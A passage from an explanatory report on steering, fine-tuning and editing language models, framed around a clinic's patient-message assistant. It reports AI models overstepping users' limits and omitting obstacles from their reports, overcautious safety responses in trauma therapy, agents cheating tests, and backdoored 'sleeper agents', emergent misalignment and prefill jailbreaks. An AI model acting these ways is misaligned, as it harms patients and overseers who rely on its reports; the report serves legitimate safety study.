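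### Steering compared with prompting

The clinic could also add a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant to flag chest symptoms even when the patient explains them away. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. Each method had to make the model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. The table gives averages over 500 concepts and also shows how well each method detected the concept in text.

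| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while difference of means scored 0.24 on both.

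Since then, better methods have narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen chose SAE features by matching them to topic tags on posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and tuned the strength of each feature separately. Their features scored nearly as high as LoRA but lower than prompting, and they describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that is less useful in production than in research. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) presents a method that learns a separate strength for each token by imitating a prompt's effect on the activations. It compares favourably with prompting on AxBench, although prompting remains better for complex instructions. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that steering can match prompting on the broadest goals but falls further behind as goals become more specific. The escalation requirement is quite specific, since the assistant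 has to flag Ruth's tight chest but not every patient with a cold.

The broadest recent comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 methods with 15 measures on the same two Gemma models. Any activation method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. In one case on the larger model, steering raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instead of English, steering often still worked, but its side effects got worse, mainly in fluency and relevance. A clinic with Spanish-speaking patients would have to test for these effects separately in Spanish.

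Prompting has an advantage in these comparisons because developers train models to follow instructions, and the clinic has no reason to give up that advantage. But it can't assume that a prompt will work. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) gave models a ratio for emergency triage that set how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless alarm, then inferred the ratio they had applied from their decisions on 1,248 case variants. Models followed the stated ratio reliably only if they were capable enough or reasoned explicitly first. Without a stated ratio, each model applied one of its own, which clinicians could not easily have predicted.

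### The triage experiment

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the test most relevant to the clinic. In *Interpretability without actionability*, they tried to correct missed hazards in triage, using 400 short cases. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those contained a hazard. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, and only 12 contained a hazard. Three physicians agreed on the labels.

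Two models wrote free-text advice on each case, and a case counted as flagged if a program found a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor" in the advice. Steerling-8B flagged 51 of the 144 hazards (35%), and Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose open model, flagged 65 (45%). Yet logistic probes on Qwen's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982 at the best layer. Basu and colleagues call the difference a "knowledge-action gap" and tried four ways of closing it.

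The first method changed the concepts in Steerling. For each case, it set the 20 concepts most associated with its type of hazard in the other cases to fixed values between 0 and 1. The second method trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the middle layer of Qwen and clamped the 20 features most associated with hazards to one or two times their average level in flagged cases.

The third method first used the logit lens to check whether words like "911" or "ambulance" were among the likely next tokens. They almost never were, and even in flagged cases their average rank at the last layer was 13,380 out of 152,064. Basu and colleagues then added a vector at layer 22, computed as the average activation for flagged hazards minus the average for missed ones. The fourth method added what they call a truthfulness separator vector, computed in the same way, at layer 23. They describe the third method's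 intervention as activation patching and the fourth's as steering, but both use the same formula, one layer apart.

| Intervention | Misses fixed | Correct flags broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
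| Qwen, vector at layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling rows cover only the cases written by the physician. The best-performing method, in the last row, raised Qwen's sensitivity from 45% to 56% (80 of 144) but left 60 of the original 79 misses uncorrected.

Basu and colleagues offer a different explanation for each failure. In Steerling, 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01, so the concepts contributed almost nothing to the output. In the SAE experiment, they think later layers compensated for the change, or the same information was present elsewhere. They read the logit-lens result as a sign that the model spreads its hazard detection over many directions and doesn't express it as likely words. They also suggest that whether the model acts on a hazard may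 depend on several factors that no single vector can capture. They conclude that regulators should ask for evidence that inspecting a model helps people correct its errors, rather than assume that it does.

### How large the gap is

The 53-percentage-point gap that the paper reports isn't meaningful, because it subtracts the sensitivity at one threshold (45.1) from an AUROC (98.2). Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. At layer 23, the probe classified 385 of the 400 cases correctly, while Qwen's advice was right on 281. Even if all 15 of the probe's errors were missed hazards, it would have caught 90% of the hazards.

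Part of that difference comes from the program that scored the advice. The prompt presented the message as shared by a care coordinator, so Qwen often used phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which were not on the program's list. With a better program, Qwen's sensitivity was 73% (105 of 144) without any steering. At least 40 of the 79 recorded misses were therefore scoring errors. Correcting the scoring added 40 detected hazards, compared with 15 from the best steering.

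A probe could do well on this test just by recognising which cases the physician wrote, because hazards make up 66% of those cases and 6% of the real messages. A rule that called every physician-written case a hazard and every real message harmless would have an AUROC of about 0.83. It would be right on 320 of the 400 cases, more than Qwen's advice as originally scored. Basu and colleagues do not report the probe's AUROC within each source, which would show how much this matters.

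The probe may also have relied on little more than vocabulary. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0, before most of the model's processing. On AxBench, a classifier that only counted words detected concepts with an AUROC of 0.914, close to the linear probe's 0.940. Basu and colleagues report no such baseline for triage. They write that the model "knows that it knows" about a hazard yet fails to act, but a probe that detects words like "overdose" would be poor evidence of this.

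Some gap probably remains after these corrections, since Qwen still missed 39 hazards with the better program. It is less clear how well the result applies to the clinic. The hazards include 37 written cases about privacy or taking prescribed medicines and only two about cardiac emergencies. Among the real messages, Qwen originally flagged 3 of 12 hazards, and a sample that small is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 7% to 59%.

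### Problems with the steering tests

Basu and colleagues built the vector for the best result from the same 65 flagged and 79 missed hazards on which they tested it, and they describe no separate test set. A vector with 3,584 entries, computed from 144 cases, can easily pick up peculiarities of those cases, so it would probably fix fewer misses among new ones. The faulty scoring makes this worse, because Qwen had actually flagged about half of the "missed" cases used to build the vector. The vector may partly separate advice to "call your doctor" from advice to "contact the provider". If so, some of the 19 corrections may be changes of wording. Basu and colleagues argue that the scoring did not bias the comparison because it affected steered and unsteered runs equally, but that would not hold if steering changed the wording.

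They also generated the text differently, sampling the baseline advice at a temperature of 1.0 but using the most probable token at every step for the steered runs. That difference alone would have changed some advice, which may be why a random direction at α = 1 fixed seven cases and broke seven. At α = 5, the vector produced a net gain of 10 cases, compared with a net loss of 6 for a random direction. They ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at α = 10, so the best result, at that strength, has no control.

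For a clinic, the paper's most serious omission is how many harmless messages Qwen flagged after steering. Before steering, it flagged 40 of the study's 256 harmless cases. The number afterwards matters because even a useless vector that made the model recommend a doctor to everyone would fix every miss.

The SAE was small, with 16,384 features, and Basu and colleagues trained it on far too little data, only 62,662 tokens, or fewer than four per feature. About 1,455 features were active at each token, whereas newer SAEs commonly keep 32 to 150. Jørgensen and Hansen found that SAEs with more active features could steer about as well as sparser ones, so density may not be the main problem. Strangely, clamping changed no result in any condition, even with random features. Later layers may have compensated for the edit, but the results would look the same if the edit was tiny or never reached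 the model. A clamp strong enough to garble the text would have distinguished these possibilities, but Basu and colleagues don't report trying one.

The Steerling results are weak evidence about concept bottlenecks in general, because Steerling could barely tell hazards from harmless cases. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. If it had flagged a random third of cases in each run, a second run without steering would have fixed about 28 of the 85 misses and broken about 31 of the 47 correct flags. The results with random concepts were close to these numbers.

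Basu and colleagues tested a safety-focused addition to the prompt on Steerling but not on Qwen, so their study cannot show whether the best steering vector would work better than one sentence of instructions.

### Detecting and controlling

Nobody seems to have repeated the triage experiment, but Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap in another task. They asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Adding the difference-of-means vector was meant to make the model refuse questions about invented places, but it refused fewer of them and made up more answers. Amplifying an SAE feature for unknown names by up to 50 times had no effect on refusals, though the model answered two fewer questions about real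 places correctly.

They then built a refusal direction from the model's output matrix by taking the rows for tokens that typically begin a refusal and subtracting the rows for tokens that begin a confident answer. It was about 83° from the detection direction they had built the same way, so the two were nearly unrelated. Rotating the detection direction by 15° towards the refusal direction worked better than using it alone. Among new questions, the model refused 73% of those with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible invented names, and wrongly refused 1.8% of those about real things.

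A simpler behaviour gave the opposite result. Gemma wraps a certain kind of computer data in formatting marks, and the researchers could use one direction both to detect this habit and, by adding it, to stop the habit in every query. This suggests that steering may work better on presentation than on behaviour that depends on what a model has recognised. For the clinic, changing the tone of a draft could be easier than getting the assistant to escalate. But Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between directions did not predict which behaviours they could steer, so the clinic would have to test each behaviour.

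*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) studied models that answer from retrieved documents and found that probes usually worked best on the residual stream, while steering worked best on MLP outputs. Steering in the last few layers sometimes made performance worse. The test used only 80 examples, but AxBench and Galeone and colleagues also support the conclusion that the best place to read a concept need not be the best place to change it.

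Basu and colleagues propose steering several layers at once, so that later layers can't undo the change. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) includes two examples in which the choice of layers mattered more than their number. Steering all 32 layers of a model left the probability of the target answer at 8% or raised it only to 16%, while steering three well-chosen layers raised it to between 98% and 100%. Two examples don't establish a success rate, and the task was answering yes or no, but they suggest that steering a single layer in the middle of Qwen was a poor test of what steering can do.

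The steering experiments described here used models with between 1 and 9 billion weights, far smaller than the ones a clinic would probably buy. Editing activations can also change a larger model's output, since swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer, but no one has tested whether steering would correct a large model's triage. Limited evidence from AxBench and the triage cost ratios suggests that prompting improves as models become more capable, so steering would have to improve as well to keep up.

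Basu and colleagues also suggest using the probe as a separate alarm. If high probe scores pick out the right messages, a clinic can send those messages straight to a nurse, rather than steering the assistant only on them to avoid disturbing the rest.

### Side effects on other abilities

A vector that improves escalation might make the assistant worse at checking doses. Raj's experiment is a good model for testing this because it keeps building, choosing and testing separate. It covers four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and making things up. One set of examples produces the vector, and a second determines the layer. Raj then picks the strength that changes the behaviour most while limiting the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks:

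C(α) ≥ −ε

C(α) is a cautious estimate of the change in accuracy on the worst-affected benchmark, taken as the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. The budget ε is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tests the result on new examples without further changes.

The changes in behaviour carried over well, with a correlation of 0.945 between the two sets, and the vectors clearly outperformed random ones of the same length. Staying within the budget was harder. On new data, 37.5% of the chosen settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within a budget of 1 point, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points. The low figure at 1 point may partly reflect noise, since each benchmark had at most 1,500 new questions. Some settings that passed also damaged abilities that Raj had not protected, and some changed the answers to multiple-choice questions without changing free text in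 the same way.

General benchmarks can miss the side effects that matter for safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering usually changed scores on two tests of knowledge by less than 5%, while attempts to get round the models' safety training succeeded more often. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Similarity between the behaviours' directions explained at most 23% of the effects. The paper offers a better way to predict which side effects will be largest, which could help the clinic decide what to test first.

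The clinic would still have to repeat its dose and scope tests with the vector switched on. Since the vector comes from one model's activations, the clinic would also need a new vector and new tests whenever the supplier replaced the model.

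## Changing behaviour by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the new behaviour persists in every later run, whereas a steering vector must be added each time. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. The clinic's supplier probably fine-tuned its model several times before selling it. With grey-box access, the clinic may be able to fine-tune the model again on its own messages.

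### Learning from examples

In supervised fine-tuning, people supply inputs together with the replies they want. The clinic might pair a few thousand old messages with the reply a nurse should have sent. A program runs the model on each pair and computes a loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the message and yₜ is the token at position t in the nurse's reply. The loss is high when the model gives the nurse's tokens low probabilities. In the earlier example, the model gave "911" a probability of 24% after "Please call". If the nurse wrote "911", that token adds −log 0.24, or 1.43, to the loss. The program then moves all the weights θ a small step η in the direction that lowers the loss:

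θ ← θ − η∇L

Once training has raised the probability of "911" to 60%, the token adds only 0.51 to the loss. But the loss weights every token in the reply equally, so a reply with forty polite words and one "911" mostly trains the model to be polite.

### Learning from feedback

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer is often another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices:

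P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The reward model scores each reply. The language model then learns to write replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common variant in which the model writes several replies to the same input and the program compares each one with the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

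Suppose the assistant writes four drafts to Ruth and only one tells her to seek help for her chest. That draft gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the good draft gets an advantage A of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training makes the good draft more likely and the others less likely. If all four drafts ignore her chest, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. This makes it hard to correct an error the model makes almost every time.

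### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Each training example has a message x, a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂. The program keeps a frozen copy of the starting model for reference, and for each reply it computes a log-ratio:

ρ(y) = log [ p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ]

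A positive log-ratio means that the reply has become more likely since training began. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β[ρ(y₁) − ρ(y₂)])

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), and β sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference.

At the start, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose that after some training the preferred reply has a log-ratio of +2, so it is 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected reply has a log-ratio of −1, so it is 0.37 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the quantity inside σ is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574, or 0.55. The size of the next update is proportional to 1 − 0.574 = 0.426, down from 0.5 at the start. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore have less influence.

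Only the difference between the log-ratios affects the loss. Values of −1 and −4 would also give 0.55, even though training would have made the preferred reply less likely. The lost probability would go to replies in neither column, which nobody has checked. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which this training was meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests but lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

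### Low-rank adapters

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each weight matrix W and training a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 weights, 0.78% as many as W. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before fine-tuning.

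The clinic could store this adapter as a separate file and remove it if something went wrong. But the adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so a new model from the supplier would need a new adapter. The adapter's small file size is a poor guide to how much it can change the model's behaviour.

### Training on simulated psychiatric patients

On AxBench, LoRA outperformed the steering vectors but not prompting. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) provides the best clinical evidence that training can add something to a good prompt. The researchers used GRPO to train Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to interview psychiatric patients by text. A second model played the patients and revealed important facts only if the interviewer had built rapport and asked the right questions. An automated rater scored each conversation.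 The trained and untrained versions received the same detailed clinical instructions and tools.

In the human test, 32 psychiatrists acted out 60 scenarios, once with each version, and 15 others graded the transcripts without knowing which was which. They rated the trained version higher in 46 of the 60 pairs and judged its list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68% of interviews, compared with 33% for the untrained one. The trained version recommended a complete and appropriate treatment in only 47% of interviews.

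In a separate safety test, the researchers used 256 simulated patients who, for example, hid a crisis behind an ordinary complaint, invented symptoms or pressed for an unsafe prescription.

| Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended an unsafe treatment | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Missed a warning sign of acute harm | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Failed to escalate a crisis | 30.5% | 12.9% |

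These percentages are shares of all 256 scenarios, but some of the risks covered, such as a user trying to extract the safety instructions, need not involve a crisis. The trained model may therefore have missed more than 12.9% of the real crises. None of the three rates counts needless escalation. This part of the study also involved no human patients or raters, and simulation exaggerated the benefit elsewhere. On the 60 scenarios from the human test, the automated rater measured an improvement of 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 1 with simulated patients, but 0.21 with psychiatrists playing the patients.

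The trained model also asked far more questions. Its interviews with the psychiatrists had a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the untrained model. Part of the gain probably came from the extra questions, and such long exchanges would be hard to reproduce in a clinic's inbox, because if the assistant asked Ruth when the tightness comes on, she might not read the question until the next day.

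The remaining failures look a lot like Ruth's message. Schmidgall and colleagues report that most occurred when patients concealed a crisis behind harmless physical complaints, for instance by mentioning access to lethal means in the middle of a routine medical story.

### Automating the repairs

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, let AI agents look for the training method. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures, including deception, unsupported claims, concealed uncertainty and obedience to instructions hidden in documents. An agent would propose a method, train a small model for about 30 minutes, receive a score and try again for up to 48 hours. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

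closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A rise from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five tests. This mean is zero if any one test fails to improve.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a different agent that also reduced failures such as flattery and political bias.

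None of the ten failures is clinical, but the clinic could copy some of the method. When the agents optimised a single test, the result did not generalise. So if the clinic trained the assistant on emergencies that patients blame on colds, it would need to test it on several other kinds of emergency, including at least one that nobody had used to choose the training method. Chen and colleagues also excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, which included building training data to imitate a test. A clinic's staff could easily build such data by accident.

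The check for lost abilities was lenient. It disqualified a method only if the whole 95% confidence interval on a general benchmark fell below the original model's, so a method that caused a moderate loss could still pass. In a clinic, such a loss might affect how well the model checks doses.

### Safety in the first few tokens

A model can do well on safety tests even when training has changed little of its behaviour. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained chat models with versions without safety training. On harmful requests, the token probabilities differed mainly at the start of the reply. A Llama 2 model without safety training gave harmful answers to about two thirds of the requests. That share fell to about 2% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, safety-trained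 models often completed a harmful answer when given its first few words.

These models are old, and current ones may have deeper training, but the same mechanism could plausibly affect the assistant. A draft that opens with "I've passed on your refill request" will probably continue as a refill note, even if the assistant has learned to write good warnings when it begins with one. Qi, Panda and colleagues made models more robust by training them on replies that begin badly and then recover. The clinic could add drafts to its training data that start with the metoprolol refill and then turn to Ruth's chest symptoms.

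Training also has trouble changing behaviour that doesn't occur during training. Barez and colleagues warn that RLHF is not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who built "sleeper agents", models that misbehave when given a trigger, and found that this behaviour survived safety training.

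### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Customers who fine-tune a model can undo its safety training without meaning to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. The share of harmful requests it answered harmfully rose from 0.3% to about 16%. The loss measures only how well the model reproduces the new replies, so it does not penalise the model for losing its old refusals. Mixing safety examples into the data helped but did not fully restore the refusals.

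Medical specialisation may carry the same risk. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites JMedEthicBench, a test of 27 models in adversarial medical conversations, which found that specialised fine-tuning made models more vulnerable. The clinic's data could have this effect because nearly every old message is a reasonable request that a nurse granted. After training on ten thousand of these messages, the assistant might also violate the scope requirement by granting a request for a diagnosis.

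### Wrong medical advice and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples in one subject can also change its behaviour in unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code; for example, it said that AI should rule over humans. The effect disappeared when the training requests said the flawed code was for a security class, so the flaws alone did not cause it.

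*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger effect from training on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Up to 40% of a model's answers to general questions were misaligned, and nearly all its answers were coherent. The effect appeared in models with as few as 500 million weights. A single rank-1 adapter, which would contain 8,192 weights on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, was enough to produce it.

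One explanation is that a model can fit bad advice either by learning many separate errors or by becoming more like someone who gives such advice, and the second change is simpler. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and used a sparse autoencoder to compare its activations before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations made such answers less frequent.

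The feature also gave an early warning, becoming more active when as little as 5% of the training advice was wrong. The researchers' behavioural test showed misalignment only once at least a quarter of the advice was wrong. Training on 120 examples of secure code was enough to realign a model trained on insecure code, at least by the same test. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues computed a direction from a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing that direction also reduced misalignment in models trained on other data.

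This is a better result for inspection than the triage experiment, because researchers used what they found in the activations to detect a problem and correct it. But they knew the problem existed and had the original model for comparison. The clinic's old replies probably contain too few errors to cause a similar problem, but a clerical mistake could. If someone swapped the preferred and rejected columns in a preference file, every example would train the assistant towards the worse reply.

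### When safety training conflicts with care

Successful safety training can still leave a model unsuited to a clinical task. Suhas and colleagues tested four models on 250 simulated moments from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress. The patient recounts a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress, while the therapist mostly helps them continue. Comforting the patient partway through can reinforce the habit of avoiding the memory. Yet Qwen 3.5 122B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-OSS-20B often told patients to breathe slowly and notice the room. Gemini treated the memory as a present emergency in 49 cases. It told one patient recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of authorities on the scene.

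Three other language models scored the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score for therapeutic appropriateness fell from 0.94 in routine cases to 0.72 in those labelled "imminent risk". The other models tested fell from 0.75–0.83 to 0.22–0.33. But only six cases had that label, and a second table in the paper gives Sonnet 0.33 for what appear to be the same cases. The hostage memory was one of the six, so the label did not always mean that the patient was in danger. The 175 cases one level below are firmer evidence. Sonnet scored 0.90 on these, and the other models tested scored 0.48 to 0.62. However, the judges often disagreed about appropriateness, and no clinician checked their scores.

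Suhas and colleagues attribute these failures to RLHF, but they did not compare any model before and after safety training. A second experiment in the paper suggests that instructions also affect how models respond. The models had to help people question unhelpful thoughts, and the prompt told them to mention crisis services only if the person expressed imminent danger. Qwen and Gemini never inserted a safety message, even after the researchers added remarks about self-harm. The description of the exposure test mentions no such instruction about crisis services.

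Sonnet added safety check-ins to 31% of the exercises with these remarks, and the judges marked it down for this. That judgment is debatable, because the escalation requirement calls for a check if a patient writes to the clinic about hurting herself.

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, recruited 43 therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. In each conversation, the client disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, one at a time. The participants marked each of the model's 829 replies for five desirable behaviours.

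The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek help, but it named a specific resource in only 41% of replies and invited the client to continue talking in 14%. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a client who disclosed past self-injury, the estimated probability of an invitation had fallen to 0.8% by the seventh turn, about a sixth of what it was at the first. Judd and colleagues worry that people may experience this as rejection. But the model also became more likely to acknowledge the risk openly.

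Each turn made the conversation longer and added a new risk factor, and the study had no comparison conversation without risk factors, so the model might withdraw from any long conversation. The study also did not test whether safety training was responsible, but OLMo's developer publishes the model's training data and code, which would help researchers investigate. Models differ in how often they acknowledge risk. In *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs in Response to High-Risk Mental Health Disclosures* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 did so in every reply, while ChatGPT, Grok and Llama did so in fewer than half.

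The best causal evidence is still the experiment by Goel and colleagues, in which two small models refused people who mentioned suicide, partly because the mention triggered the models' response to harmful requests. More safety training of the same general kind could strengthen that response without teaching the models to tell distress from a harmful request.

### Scope and GPT-6.1 Astra

Staying in scope can also conflict with being useful. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and it was less reliable in describing what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra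 model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that in safety and alignment "there's a trade-off".

OpenAI had described the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI has not explained the reversal, so nobody outside the company can say whether fine-tuning caused it. Training a model to push past obstacles could plausibly have this effect, because a user's limit is one kind of obstacle.

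Later models gave mixed results. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that this cheaper model stays within scope more often than GPT-5.6 Terra. The blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI also adjusted how readily the models refuse high-risk requests, because they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. These are all OpenAI's own measurements of agents that carry out long tasks, but they give the clinic a reason to check scope again after every update, including one that improves the drafts.

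### Fine-tuning the message assistant

If training reduced the assistant's 60 misses in 300 emergencies by the same proportion as in the psychiatric simulation, about 25 would remain, or 8% of emergencies. That would be a worthwhile improvement but would not meet the escalation requirement, even if it allowed one miss in a hundred.

If the clinic trained on 200 of the emergency messages and found no misses among the other 100, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. The clinic would probably have to write more emergency messages itself, and the assistant might learn to recognise the writer's style. The training set would also need harmless messages that mention the same symptoms. Otherwise the assistant could reduce its misses by flagging everyone who mentions them, including people with colds.

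For the scope requirement, the examples should show where the boundary lies and what the model should do there. A preferred reply to "Is this angina?" would leave the diagnosis to a clinician and send the message to a nurse at once. A plain refusal would stay in scope but leave Ruth without help. In the psychiatric simulation, unsafe treatment recommendations fell from 16 scenarios to 2, an encouraging result on a related point. But two failures in 256 scenarios are compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

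The clinic should try a written protocol before fine-tuning. In the suicide study, a protocol removed most of Phi-4-mini's faulty replies without changing the model's weights, and the clinic could withdraw it in a minute. Fine-tuning is worth trying on the errors that remain, since the psychiatric study found that it helped even when the model already had detailed instructions. But fine-tuning is more likely than a protocol to change other behaviour unintentionally, so the clinic would have to repeat its dose, scope and escalation tests afterwards.

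Fine-tuning is a poor way to make very small changes. If the approved maximum dose of metoprolol changed, the clinic would want the assistant to use the new number and otherwise behave as before. Training it on new examples could change far more than that number.

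## Editing or removing single pieces of knowledge

Suppose, as an invented example, that the approved maximum dose of metoprolol falls from 400 mg a day to 200 mg. The assistant's training data contained the old figure many times, so the assistant may keep using it in drafts. With white-box access, the clinic could try model editing, a calculated change to the model's weights that ideally replaces this one fact and leaves everything else unchanged. Related methods aim to remove knowledge without replacing it.

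### A layer as a lookup table

The best-known editing methods treat a model's MLPs as stores of facts. Zhang and colleagues explain that an MLP's first matrix detects patterns in the residual stream, which work as keys, and its second matrix writes back matching information, which works as values. At the word "metoprolol", the key would identify the drug and the value would hold what the model associates with it, perhaps including the dose.

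Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts. They used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". Then they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely, and restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones made it more likely again. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at that token.

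Their editor, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes the second matrix W of one such MLP. To get the key k\*, it runs the model on short texts that end in the subject's name and averages the vectors that reach W at the name's last token. To get the value v\*, it searches for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing the model's general description of the subject. The new matrix is

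Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

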